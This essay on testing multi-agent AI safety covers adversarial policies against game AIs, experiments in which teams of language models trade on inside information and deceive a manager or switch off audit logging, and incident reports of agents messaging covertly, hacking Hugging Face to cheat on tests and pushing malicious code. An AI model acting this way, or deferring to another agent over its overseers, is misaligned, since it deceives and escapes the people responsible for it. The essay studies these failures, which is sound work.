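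An attacker may fail to find an exploit because of how it was trained. For example, M-FOS exploited LOLA when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, but not when it was trained with PPO.

Joint training is closer to deployment, but the same agents can settle on different equilibria in different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Jaques favours joint training for language models and reports large safety gains from training a model together with its attackers. She also says this procedure can produce a provably safe model. If the proof concerns an equilibrium, as proofs about such games often do, it applies only once training has reached one.

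Varying how fast partners learn extends the earlier comparison between partners that keep learning and partners whose learning the tester has stopped. Short tests can mislead because a rival that needs 2,000 encounters to discover a weakness will look harmless in a test of 300.

The number of agents can matter just as much. Suppose each pair of agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a violation in each episode, independently of other pairs. Two agents would have a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so 4.4 per cent of their episodes would contain at least one violation. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, which raises the figure to 99.3 per cent.

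To compare a group fairly with a single agent, the tester should give both the same total budget. Otherwise the group may fail more often only because it makes more attempts. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that toy games with current language models cannot give robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It proposes measuring specific properties of agents instead, including some that appear only when agents interact, and then studying how those properties affect outcomes.

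### What 300 clean episodes are worth

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent episodes without a violation. If the true violation rate were p per episode, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.0099, so the rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives nearly the same bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

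The bound covers only the other agents as they were in the test, and does not extend to agents that learn afterwards, including the same agents a week later. If the others learn during the test, the episodes are not independent. A tester can avoid this by saving copies of the others at several stages of their learning, freezing each copy, and running fresh episodes with it. Testing ten copies gives ten chances of a falsely reassuring result, so for 95 per cent confidence overall, each copy needs about 530 clean episodes instead of 300.

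With trained attackers, the number of training runs matters as well as the number of episodes. If a tester trains ten attackers independently and all of them fail, the chance that another such run would succeed could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper limit to below 5 per cent takes 59 runs, all of which must fail. Even then, the result applies only to the training method and budget tested.

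### Opponents trained to win

The best-known evidence that ordinary opponents are a poor test comes from *Adversarial Policies* (2020), by Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues. They started with simulated robots that had learned two-player sports by playing against each other, then stopped one player from learning and trained a new opponent against it. In one of the sports, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, and the new one won 86 per cent. The new blocker lay on the ground throughout, in positions that the runner had not met in training, and the runner lost control of its movements.

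When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did better against the new blocker and worse against ordinary ones. Retraining the runner protected it from that blocker, but repeating the attack produced another blocker that could beat it.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues applied the same idea to Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could beat the opponent. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

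In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences. One trained the program on the kind of positions the attack exploits, a second alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, which won between 78 and 91 per cent of games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

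These results are several years old and concern game players that did not learn during a match. They still show that a player's strength against ordinary opponents does not carry over to opponents trained to beat that player, and that a defence can look strong if testers try only the previous attacker against it. Language models can have the same weakness. In the coin game, a small model learned to exploit a frozen copy of a much larger one.

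### Teams of language models

The proof that corrigibility does not compose shows that a group can fail even if every member would pass alone. It does not show how often this happens, and developers rarely measure it. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment job. The public advice was to hold a stock, but the agent also received inside information about a coming merger. It decided whether to trade, reported its reasons to a manager, and then answered a direct question about what it knew. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the last made the decision and reported it. The researchers did not prompt the agents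 to use the inside information or to hide it.

The experiment covered seven open-weight models, four sets of instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. Each combination had 100 trials, for a total of 2,800 rollouts (complete runs) per kind of pressure in each configuration.

| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
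| The same, under existential pressure only | 41.5% | 95.6% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The first report after an insider trade was deceptive about 91 per cent of the time in both configurations, so teams differed mainly in how often they made the trade.

Some of the difference could come from having three agents. If each member were independently as likely to trade as a single agent, and one willing member were enough for the team to trade, teams would trade in at most 1 − (1 − 0.354)³, or 73 per cent, of runs. (This is a maximum because the rate varies between models and conditions.) The overall rate of 68.2 per cent is within that limit. But under existential pressure, teams traded in 95.6 per cent of runs, above the limit of 80 per cent for that condition. Something else must have contributed, such as the agents' messages or the division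 of roles.

No model's parameters changed during the comparison, so it is evidence about composition, not learning. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and an automated judge classified their behaviour.

Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, with an honest model of the same size or smaller guiding each one. Sustained deception fell from 62 to 15 per cent of runs in teams and from 31 to 6 per cent in single agents. The tests did not include agents trained to undo this improvement.

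In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) gave copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, two simulated tasks. In the deployment task, agents exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring software, and a rule required them to keep audit logging on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The rate was 40 per cent when the agents had an incentive to do so, 13 per cent in neutral conditions and 10 per cent under pressure. In the approval task, agents handled requests such as refunds and data exports, and could approve one only after an independent desk had confirmed the necessary checks. None of their 1,800 decisions broke this rule.

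Those 1,800 decisions came from 300 episodes, and decisions within an episode are not independent. The clean record therefore supports an upper bound of about 1 per cent of episodes, not 3/1,800, or 0.17 per cent, of decisions. Each of the three conditions had only 100 episodes, so its bound is about 3 per cent. The same model broke the logging rule hundreds of times, which suggests that a clean record on one task is little evidence about another.

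Chidichimo removed messages from the conversation and had the same agent decide again, but did not run the tasks with a lone agent. The experiment covered 485 violations that the messages had made more likely.

| Messages removed | Violations when the agent decided again |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| The single most necessary message | 64% |
| A selected group, 2.7 messages on average | 9% |

In 61 per cent of these cases, several messages each gave enough support for the violation, so removing any one of them made little difference. An auditor who tested messages one at a time could have concluded that none mattered. Some of the supporting messages were the deciding agent's own, but in 74 per cent of cases they directly included a message from another agent. The model's parameters stayed fixed here too, so the result concerns how messages combine.

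Removing messages can also disrupt good decisions, so it is not a safe repair by itself. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out impostors, removing the supporting information reduced repeat votes against a real impostor from 92 to 54 per cent.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In an August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argued that three recent incidents depended on several agents acting together. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used the company's model Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group split the work into harmless-looking parts and gave them to separate agents. This is the same kind of failure as in the example of the two office programs, which could leak records only by acting together. The hackers supplied the harmful goal, so the failure did not require misaligned agents or any learning.

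The largest incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents working on separate tasks found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, led an outside inquiry. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most wanted information that would help them cheat on the test.

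Some of this evidence concerns composition. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Messages also changed individual agents' decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that paused when it recognised an action as unauthorised, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead.

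OpenAI also has some evidence of learning, because severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. However, the rise does not show that the agents were adapting to one another. To test that, OpenAI would have to compare the run with one in which agents could not find each other's messages. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

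The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the other incident in July 2026, during its own test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human reviewer stopped it.

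These accounts differ from Anderson's review on two points. Anderson's opening summary describes Anthropic agents coordinating while they pressured the project's maintainer. AISI attributes the pressure to one agent and separately lists collaboration, in which an agent left public offers to work with others and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Anderson also wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the OpenAI group. OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes agents that refused to take part and some that acted to stop a transfer of private data. METR found no agents that tried to alert a human.

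### Were the agents already misaligned?

Anderson suggests a simpler explanation for much of the OpenAI incident, that the agents were already misbehaving before they met. METR's findings support this. Agents usually came across the messages while looking for a way to cheat, often because their task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

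The agents that communicated were an unusual minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active in the group quickly joined the attack, but this figure cannot be applied to agents in general. In AISI's incident, one agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the actions.

Weak safeguards on individual agents also contributed to the harm. OpenAI later found that running its models with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by more than a factor of 100. Better single-agent safeguards might have prevented much of the harm, regardless of how much the group added to it.

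Still, individual misalignment does not explain why an agent with doubts went ahead on another agent's word, or how the group achieved more than its members could alone. To separate the causes, a tester could run the same tasks under four conditions, with the same total budget in each:

1. Agents work alone.
2. Each agent can read a fixed record of other agents' messages.
3. Agents exchange live messages, but nobody's parameters change.
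4. Agents exchange live messages and continue training.

If violations are as common in the first condition as in the others, the problem lies in the individual agents. A rise in the second or third condition would point to the messages or the live interaction, and a further rise in the fourth would point to learning. Outside researchers cannot run this comparison on the main model from the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research.
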